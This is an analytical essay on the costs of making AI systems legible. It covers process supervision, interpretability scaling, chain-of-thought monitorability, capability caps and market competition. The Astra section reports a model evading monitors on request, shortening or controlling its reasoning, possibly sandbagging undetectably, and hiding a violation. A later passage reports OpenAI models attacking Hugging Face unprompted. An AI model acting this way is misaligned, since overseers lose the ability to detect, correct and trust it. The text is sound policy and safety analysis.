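In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school mathematics. Both gave similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome-based feedback needed less labelling. But getting correct steps as well as correct answers required either feedback on individual steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best results cut wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 per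 cent.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, used harder competition problems. People marked about 800,000 steps, and a reward model learned from them to estimate the chance that each step was correct. Multiplying those chances gives a score for the whole solution. Five steps at 0.95 each score 0.77, but lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.24. When this reward model picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, it chose a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model that had learned only from final answers. The researchers called this improvement a negative alignment tax.

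These results don't contradict the 20-point tax in OpenAI's later experiment, because the two experiments rewarded different things. A correct step usually helps a model reach the right answer, so rewarding correct steps also encourages right answers, but rewarding solutions that convince a small verifier may not. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward model to choose between finished solutions, not to train the solver, so they measured how much a better reward model helps and not what a model loses when it is trained to write differently. Neither experiment tested whether people could judge the solutions more quickly or accurately.

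Process supervision did not become the main way to train reasoning models. Human marking is expensive, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, and their own method needs only the final answers. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model lists step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct, and models learned to exploit the reward model. It relied mainly on rewards for final answers. An early version trained this way mixed languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance, a small legibility tax on a much more capable model than those in the school-mathematics experiments.

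Leading models now solve nearly all grade-school problems, so repeating OpenAI's experiment on them would leave almost no room to measure any accuracy lost by training for legibility. A useful repeat would need problems that the strongest models still often get wrong but that judges can score reliably. It would also have to avoid scoring the solver's own reasoning, which developers now monitor for misconduct.

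## Whether the cost of legibility rises or falls with scale

Researchers have measured most legibility taxes on models much smaller than the ones companies now sell. Those figures overstate what a legibility requirement would cost if the tax falls as models grow, and understate it if the tax rises.

### A fixed multiple or a growing one

As developers train language models with more computing power, C, the models get better at predicting text, and their loss, L, usually falls along a power law:

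L = E + A × C^(−γ)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, A sets the height of the curve, and a larger exponent, γ, makes the loss fall faster. (The curves for Steerling-8B leave out E and write the exponent as a negative number.)

Suppose a legible design and an opaque one have the same E and γ and differ only in A. The legible design then needs a fixed multiple of the opaque design's computing power to reach the same loss:

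multiple = (legible A / opaque A)^(1/γ)

If γ is 0.05 and the legible design's A is 2 per cent higher, the multiple is about 1.5, a legibility tax of about 50 per cent for small and large models alike.

If the legible design has a worse exponent, the multiple grows with scale. In this invented example, the multiple starts at 1.5 in both cases, and the worse exponent is 0.045.

| Opaque model's computing power, relative to the smallest test | Multiple with a fixed offset | Multiple with a worse exponent |
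|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 | 15 |

The legible design might also have a higher E. If its loss can never fall below 2.0, no amount of computing power will let it match an opaque model with a loss of 1.95.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to train both designs at several budgets and calculate the multiple at each. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies this method to design changes unrelated to legibility. It plots the logarithm of L − E against the logarithm of C, which gives straight lines whose slopes depend on the exponent, so parallel lines mean a fixed offset. The benefit of one change, adding depth to a model partway through training, rose from the equivalent of 1.09 times the computing power to 1.16 times. The paper treats this as evidence of a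 better exponent.

Such small differences are easy to get wrong, because researchers have to estimate E. Suppose ten times the computing power lowers a model's loss from 3.0 to 2.7. The exponent is 0.046 if E is 0, but 0.155 if E is 2. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that researchers should test their fits by extrapolating, not just report the values that best match existing data. Guide Labs' extrapolation to Steerling-8B tested only one of the two curves.

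There is some reason to expect the cost of legibility to be a fixed offset. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that changes such as added depth lowered the curve of error against training data but might not improve its exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, while the coefficients, such as A, depend on the data and the architecture. If that is right, most legible designs would cost a constant multiple of what other designs cost, whatever the scale.

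However, the 2026 experiments on model growth suggest that some design changes do alter the exponent. Liu and Gore also attribute part of the scaling to superposition, the packing of many features into fewer neurons. Weight-sparse transformers are supposed to reduce superposition, so they may not share the usual exponent. The theory therefore gives the least assurance that the usual exponent holds for the designs that do most to make a network's inner layers readable.

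The small offset that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling-8B's concept layer is in the exponent, so the multiple it implies changes with scale. On their fits for ordinary models, the multiple would fall by almost two-thirds over a thousandfold increase in computing power, though part of this fall comes from the outsized concept layers in their smallest models. They also project that the layer's share of the weights will fall from 4 per cent to below 1 per cent in the largest models. This projection assumes that a much more capable model would not need a longer list of concepts.

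Other designs have been hard to scale at all. Some make each layer express its activations through a long learned list of features, and storing these lists takes a lot of memory. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) replaces the learned lists with a fixed rule that adds no weights, and reports a "modest interpretability tax" at the scale of GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, had only 1.5 billion weights, so this result is little help in predicting the tax on today's leading models.

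### Olah's curve

Comparing computing power at equal loss is fair only if the legible design stays equally legible as it grows. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, had a theory of how legibility changes with a model's power. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes it as a curve with four stretches:

1. Very simple models, such as linear ones, are easy to understand.
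2. Somewhat more powerful models are confusing, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions of them.
3. Still more powerful models form clearer concepts, so they become easier to understand until they reach roughly human ability.
4. Beyond that, their concepts stay clear but become alien to people.

Olah confirmed in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that this account of his views was fairly accurate. He expected the fourth stretch of the curve to be a slope, where concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but increasingly hard to learn. Hubinger thinks the decline may occur only because the curve assumes an unaided human reader. A person with AI assistance might still understand the concepts, which is another reason for a legibility test to specify the reader's tools.

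The first stretch seems real but short. In the apartment-price experiment, eight visible weights were already too many to help people guess a linear model's predictions. The second stretch is consistent with the finding that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. But large language models have such neurons too, so small models' limited capacity can't be the whole explanation.

Olah's evidence for the third stretch came from image recognition, where he found InceptionV1 (2014) easier to interpret than AlexNet (2012). InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about a twelfth as many weights, so the comparison supports a link between legibility and ability, not size. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, called the evidence weak. Researchers could see that image networks had concepts resembling human ones, but often didn't know how the networks constructed them. He also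 pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People understand their own concepts, for example, but neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from a brain's wiring.

Guide Labs has since produced more direct evidence. As computing power rose about a thousandfold, its models with concept layers improved on all four of the company's measures of interpretability. They recognised the named concepts more accurately, separated them more cleanly from the unnamed ones, relied less on the remainder that no concept covers, and represented the concepts internally in ways that better matched their names. This is encouraging, but Guide Labs trained the models to use these concepts. The results show that larger models learn to do so more successfully, but they don't show that an ordinary model would develop clearer concepts by itself. OpenAI's researchers could not keep their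 weight-sparse models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which suggests that legibility gets harder with scale.

There is hardly any evidence on the fourth stretch. One commenter asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Olah guessed that it must have concepts that human players lack, but called this wild speculation. Filan noted that players had learned a lot from the moves of such programs, but he knew of nobody who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside them. Steerling-8B is too weak to test the idea, and software built its library of named concepts from phrases that people can already understand. Any alien concepts would have to be among its unnamed ones, so it would be a warning sign if larger models relied more on those.

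Even if Olah is right about concepts, a larger model contains more of them. He thought researchers could eventually translate a network into readable code, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Reading 30 million lines at one line a second would take nearly a year. A regulator would have limited time to test legibility, so a larger model could be less legible in that test even if each concept were clearer.

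### GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning

Olah's curve describes the concepts inside a network, not chains of thought. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with models of different sizes suggested that larger models are harder to monitor when they reach the same performance with less written reasoning. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

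OpenAI tested Astra and Sol with its existing monitorability evaluations and some newer ones, using Sol as the monitor. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, both when it read only the chain of thought and when it also read the actions and outputs. When it read only the actions and outputs, it did better on Astra, although in one test this was because Astra hid a violation more clumsily than Sol did.

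Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and some of which were empty. In several tests, the gap between the models mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length. A developer willing to accept a monitorability tax could therefore recover some of the loss.

Longer reasoning did not help in every test. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, while the reason given in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the opinion. The hospital's pharmacist could face the same problem if a note recorded that the patient wanted a higher dose. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the pharmacist might learn more from the answer than from the reasoning.

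OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their chains of thought by telling them, for example, to alternate between capital and small letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. The ability is harmless in itself, but a model could use it to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar increase, from 48 to 93 per cent. In both sets of tests, longer reasoning was harder to control.

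Astra evaded monitoring far more successfully than Sol when OpenAI told it to. In one test, Astra wrote less and became harder to catch after just learning that a monitor would read its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. Astra could also lower its measured monitorability when asked to, but could not raise it. A regulator relying on such a score might therefore be measuring, in part, how the model chose to behave during the test.

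The results were better for tasks that require written reasoning. OpenAI asked the models to secretly solve hard mathematics problems, on which Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while doing other work. A monitor with access to everything always detected this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside text that appears to be about something else, which supports the argument from necessity. OpenAI also stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

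Three days after the system card, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay on the same trend. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and writes that its ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of training pressure.
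- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

Pachocki has little motive to exaggerate a weakness in his own company's main method, so the admission deserves some weight. His explanation is less certain. Only the third reason follows fairly directly from scale, while the first comes from how companies use and train their models. Astra also reportedly passes data through some of its layers more than once, though *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the negative trend doesn't depend on changes in architecture. Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of size.

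He hopes that developers can slow or reverse the trend, for example by training monitors that read a model's activations as well as its text. Such a monitor might detect misconduct better, but it would not make the reasoning more legible to a person.

### How much models can do without writing

The necessity argument weakens as models learn to do more between one written token and the next. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this ability with a route puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees a jumbled list of the connections and the name of the point at the end of one path, and must name the first point after the centre on that path without writing any intermediate steps. The start of every path looks alike, so the model has to trace the connections between the end point and the centre.

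The researchers trained models only on right answers, with puzzles of a single length, so the models could not build up from easier puzzles. They counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than guessing.

| Model | Longest path it learned to handle |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, with further training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
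| GPT-5.4, shown a few examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many weights as the small transformer, yet it solved puzzles only two steps longer. Larger models improved much more on puzzles with many paths. When models could write out their working, they solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 weight updates.

On this evidence, silent planning improves very slowly with scale, and long plans will probably stay in the text for some time. But the limit seems to be what models learn during training rather than what they can compute. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 silent steps from a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. A developer's ordinary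 training data might contain such a mixture by accident. GPT-5.4's result is also a lower bound, because the researchers could not train it on the puzzle.

A measurement on Astra suggests much faster progress. The AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems to answer without a chain of thought, then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving. OpenAI's system card gives the results as 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, an 8.6-fold increase in one generation. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate Astra's result.

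The two results don't necessarily conflict. A problem that takes a person half an hour may need few consecutive steps from a model that recognises the right method at once, whereas the route puzzle rules out such shortcuts. Xu and colleagues also didn't test any model as recent as Astra. The mathematics result may matter more for monitoring, since a model looking for a way to cheat could also use shortcuts.

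The post on Astra's architecture mentions another estimate, from experiments on models with published weights. Multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 was enough to double the time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, an 8.6-fold increase in the time horizon would take about 2.3 times as many layers. The post's author, who worked on those experiments, is not very confident in the exact figure because the models differed in other ways. If the figure is roughly right, a fairly generous limit on opaque serial depth would allow a large increase in silent reasoning.

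### Opposite directions

Scale may make a model's structure more legible but its reasoning less so. Guide Labs' models became easier to interpret as they grew, with no sign of a growing penalty for interpretability, while OpenAI's models became harder to monitor. A plausible explanation is that a larger network has more room for clear concepts and the extra parts that display them, but less need to write its reasoning down.

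The evidence for a rising trend in structure is much weaker than the evidence for a falling trend in written reasoning. It comes from one company's study of its own design, which leaves the transformer beneath the concept layer opaque, and the study stops at 8 billion weights. Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but training them probably takes thousands of times as much computing power as training Steerling-8B did. If computing power increased another thousandfold, an error of 0.005 in the exponent, the same size as the difference in the invented example above, would roughly double the multiple. A matched pair of models with 70 billion weights, one with a concept layer and one without, would be a much better guide than further analysis of the existing fits.

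Evidence for the decline in written reasoning comes from two organisations and from models in commercial use, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of Astra's size from that of its training. Whatever the cause, Sol's scores would have been a poor guide to Astra's, so a regulator couldn't assume that one model's monitorability results apply to the next.

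## Whether the requirement caps capability

A developer can pay a legibility tax in money, time or a few points of accuracy. Some critics make a stronger claim, that above a certain level of ability no legible system exists at any price. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system is legible only if a human can follow it in a limited time.
2. Performance well above human level needs concepts that no human can grasp, or chains of steps that no human can follow.
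3. A legibility rule therefore forbids such performance.

Even if both premises are true, the rule forbids opaque systems only in the uses it covers, so anyone could still sell an opaque chess program. A developer could also use an opaque system in the laboratory to search for a better dosing formula, then sell the hospital only the formula, which the pharmacist can read.

### Speed, breadth and memory

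Superhuman ability doesn't have to come from ideas that are new to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Only the third clearly requires new concepts.

Suppose the hospital's software checks every patient's prescriptions each night for dangerous pairs of drugs. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 drugs, more than a pharmacist can remember. Reading 2,000 patients' charts at ten minutes each would take her 333 hours. The software is far better at this job than she is. It is also legible, because it only looks up each pair in a list, and she can check any warning against the same list in seconds.

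Speed can also make a system impossible to follow. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. It judged them by features that chess players know, such as the safety of the king, but a person who looked at one position a second would need more than six years to review one second of its search. Premise 2 is right about chains of steps like this one, even though every step is simple.

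Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so people can sometimes skip the search. Someone looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,633 might try dividing it by each prime number in turn and succeed at the 24th, which is 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find, especially when software can check every step.

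Being able to check an output is a good reason to trust some superhuman results, but it doesn't by itself satisfy a legibility requirement, so a regulator convinced by this argument would have to relax the rule. Relaxing it would not help much with a frail patient's dose, because the effects may take months to appear and nobody will see what a different dose would have done.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

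Premise 2 also assumes that concepts foreign to people now will stay that way. The most direct test of this assumption used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and the concepts human players use. Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

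AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and rates positions, with a search through possible lines of play. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), explains how the researchers extracted concepts from it:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. These are likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
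2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and some worse lines that its search also considered. Record the network's activations along the preferred line, z⁺, and along the worse ones, z⁻.
3. Look for a list of numbers, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. The method favours lists made up mostly of zeros, so that each captures a single idea. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, reverse the inequality.

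Suppose the preferred line gives the invented activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while a worse line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 5). The list v = (1, 0) passes because it scores the preferred line higher at both steps, 3 to 1 and then 4 to 2. The list (0, 1) fails at the first step, where it scores the preferred line 1 and the worse line 2.

Many lists that pass are useless or stand for something players already know, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the full version less than 20 per cent of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared its improvement with the improvement from training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

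The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and as many from human games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

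The pupils were four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. They tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated a concept, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried again on new positions. In one example, White's strongest pieces are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples.

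The results suggest that the lessons made the grandmasters better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments showed that they understood and appreciated its plans. But the study included only four players, and because it compared their results with their own earlier ones, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The study still weakens premise 2, because it suggests that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge. AlphaZero probably also became more legible to the study's four participants, since finding its move in a new position is a form of forward simulation.

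However, the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts. Many of those were probably noise, or applied to only one position, but some may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on such concepts. Its four participants were also among the best chess players alive, and a hospital can't staff its pharmacy with people of comparable expertise in pharmacology.

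### Readers with tools and colleagues

Premise 1 leaves open who the human is and what help she may have. Suppose an AI system justifies a treatment plan in 10,000 steps. One reviewer who spent a minute on each step would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A hundred reviewers could finish in under two hours if each checked 100 steps and wrote a short summary for the doctor in charge.

The summaries introduce a new risk. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving out something important, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Giving every part to two reviewers raises that chance to 99 per cent, provided they don't tend to overlook the same things.

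Teams also need reasoning that divides cleanly into parts. A hundred people may each understand their own part while nobody understands why the parts add up to a safe treatment. That would fail Bloomfield's test, which requires the people who accept responsibility for a decision to understand the risks.

Tools can help a reader understand much more, as the program that searches a million-branch decision tree does. A second AI model that explains the first is a harder case. If the second model is just as opaque, the doctor has only moved her trust from one system to the other. A regulator could reasonably allow such an assistant if experiments showed that readers who used it were better at predicting the first system's behaviour, including its failures. A rule that allowed every assistant would not cap capability, but it would provide little assurance.

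The cap therefore depends on the reader, tools and time that the regulator specifies in the rule. It can be higher than what one unaided person can follow, and it should rise as the tools improve.

### When no short explanation exists

Better tools may not be enough to make every system legible. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The method is simple, since it works backwards from checkmate, but even grandmasters often see no plan in the moves. There may be a plan nobody has found, or the only explanation of such a win may be the enormous list of moves and replies.

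Some rules have no short explanation. A rule that answers yes or no on the basis of 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient must cover 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of facts. It can answer either way for each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 can hold only 100³⁰⁰⁰ different texts, or about 2^19,932. Almost none of the possible rules can therefore fit on a page, whatever language the writer uses.

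Useful medical rules are not a random sample of all possible rules. The results for tabular data suggest that fairly simple rules often do nearly as well as the best opaque model. But nobody has found a one-page rule for recognising a bird in a photograph, and people can't fully explain how they do it.

A partial explanation may also be enough. A regulator needs to predict only the dangerous outputs, and a short account that omits nearly all the detail might allow that. A legibility requirement would therefore allow superhuman systems whose advantage comes from memory, breadth or teachable ideas. It would exclude systems whose advantage comes from a mass of detail that nobody can condense, unless a partial explanation could predict their dangerous outputs.

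### A cap that lifts

The cap on capability is temporary if a system is kept off the market only because nobody understands it yet, since research can remove that obstacle. The cap may be permanent if the system has no short explanation. Some recent proposals explicitly set a temporary cap by tying the limit on capability to progress in understanding.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a simpler limit, in which developers might agree to restrict the growth of the most advanced AI capabilities to a certain rate per year. This would slow progress, but capability would keep rising whether or not anyone learned to understand the models.

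In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, instead calls for common limits that developers commit to not crossing until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in initial training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep pace.

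The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that the chief scientist did not specify a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. Developers can game monitorability scores, and Astra could lower its own score when asked to, so the milestone may be harder to define than the limit.

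Pachocki's proposal also differs from a legibility requirement because it would limit development, rather than judge each system when a developer wants to deploy it. It would hold back even a perfectly legible model if the model was too capable. The limit might also be lifted without any model becoming more legible. An opaque program that read activations and reliably detected misconduct could replace chain-of-thought monitoring and meet the milestone, even though people could follow the model no better than before.

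### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the calculation averages the logarithms of those probabilities over all n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × sum of ln(probability of each token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is the loss that appears in scaling curves. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

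OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The table gives the values Pachocki links to new abilities and the perplexities calculated from them.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What he associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
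| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities that he can't predict |

Perplexity scores are hard to compare across different companies' models because they depend on how each model's software splits text into tokens, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* and Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* both point out. Suppose two models each give a 400-byte passage a total probability of e⁻⁸⁰. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00, although they predict the passage equally well. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens would give both models the same score, 0.29 bits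 per byte.

Microsoft has already made a direct comparison, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. Suleyman also suggests bits per byte for wider use. Other companies would still need a shared test text, and a developer could make a model look weaker by leaving similar text out of its training.

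The score also misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later, after the shift to reasoning models. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress between the two.

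This gap partly helps keep models monitorable. Pachocki gives better initial training as one reason for the decline in monitoring. A perplexity limit would restrict initial training while still letting developers get more out of written reasoning, which a monitor has some chance of reading. But it would not stop later training from making that reasoning misleading.

Nobody knows the lowest perplexity that a model could reach, so it is hard to tell how large an improvement is. Going from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss if the lowest possible value is 0.6, but 13 per cent if it is 0.3. Nobody could foresee which abilities would appear at which score either, as Pachocki admits, so setting the limit at 0.70 would mean guessing where the danger begins.

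Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because it also reflects improvements in efficiency. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, calls it a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Pachocki proposes using it with other measurements, which could cover some of what it misses. Perplexity seems useful as a warning that a company's new model is much more capable than its last, but it is not yet good enough to be the only test in a rule that binds several companies.

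### Defect or purpose

Critics such as London consider a cap on capability a defect because it could deny patients a more accurate system. Many supporters of legibility also want to avoid a cap, and Rudin's narrower ban would not reduce accuracy. Pachocki sees a cap as a way to gain time for research on monitoring.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, go further and treat a cap on capability as part of the purpose. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, they argued for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They want such limits "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

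They say developers could raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people themselves become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, and the test for the first threshold should focus on monitorability. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reproduces a post on X in which Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. After that, he writes, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Better monitoring would raise the near-term limit but not necessarily the one society sets.

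Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a less restrictive idea on the same day. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. The pause would slow development without capping capability, though he also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases.

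None of these proposals binds anyone yet, including rivals who might ignore a limit. But someone who agrees with Altman and Brockman can accept that the requirement would cap capability and see nothing wrong with that.

A legibility requirement would be a poor way to cap capability. It would block a small, weak neural network that nobody can interpret, but it might allow a system that outperforms every expert, as long as the system explained each decision well. If that system made a million decisions a day, people could understand any one of them but couldn't keep up with them all.

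## Competition from opaque systems

Developers who keep their systems legible may lose customers to rivals who don't, which is why Leike thought even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive. But legibility also has commercial benefits, and a simple model with invented numbers illustrates how large a tax those benefits could offset.

### Two developers and a tax

Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million a year. If they sell the same kind of system, each earns $50 million. If only one sells an opaque system, its product is better or cheaper, and it takes $200,000 a year from its rival for every percentage point of the legibility tax.

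A legible developer also gains $6 million a year, whatever its rival does. Its engineers find faults faster, which is worth $3 million. Some customers pay extra for a system they can inspect, which brings in $2 million. The developer pays $1 million less in damages because it catches more mistakes before they hurt anyone.

| Designs | Earnings with a 10% tax | Earnings with a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|
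| Both legible | $56m each | $56m each |
| One legible, one opaque | Legible $54m, opaque $52m | Legible $36m, opaque $70m |
| Both opaque | $50m each | $50m each |

With a 10 per cent tax, each developer earns more by staying legible, whichever design its rival chooses, but with a 100 per cent tax, each earns more by going opaque. Each then earns $50 million, but would have earned $56 million if both had stayed legible. A developer that returned to a legible design alone would earn only $36 million.

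The choice flips at this threshold:

threshold = (gains from legibility − gains from opacity) / earnings lost per point of tax

Here it is 6 / 0.2, or a tax of 30 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Courts make opaque developers pay another $4m a year in damages | 50% |
| Legibility becomes twice as useful for finding faults | 45% |
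| Customers stop paying extra for legibility | 20% |
| Customers become twice as sensitive to price and performance | 15% |
| Opacity saves $4m a year by keeping reasoning from copiers | 10% |

Finding faults may be highly valuable to companies that build AI agents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, who expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. If he is right, the threshold will rise as models become more capable.

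Cheaper opaque products may still tempt customers, since Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. Liability matters because the model includes only the developers. Unless the law makes developers pay for harm to a patient, they have little financial reason to consider it.

The last row concerns distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Kahn suggests that reasoning in activations would make a model harder to copy this way. But a developer can hide a chain of thought from customers and still read it. OpenAI has done this since its first reasoning model, and Pachocki gives preventing distillation as a secondary reason. Preventing distillation is therefore a weak reason to make a model opaque, unless a legibility requirement forces developers to show the raw reasoning to every customer. A rule that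 required the reasoning to be legible to an inspector, rather than to customers, would avoid that problem.

### Ways to reason without writing

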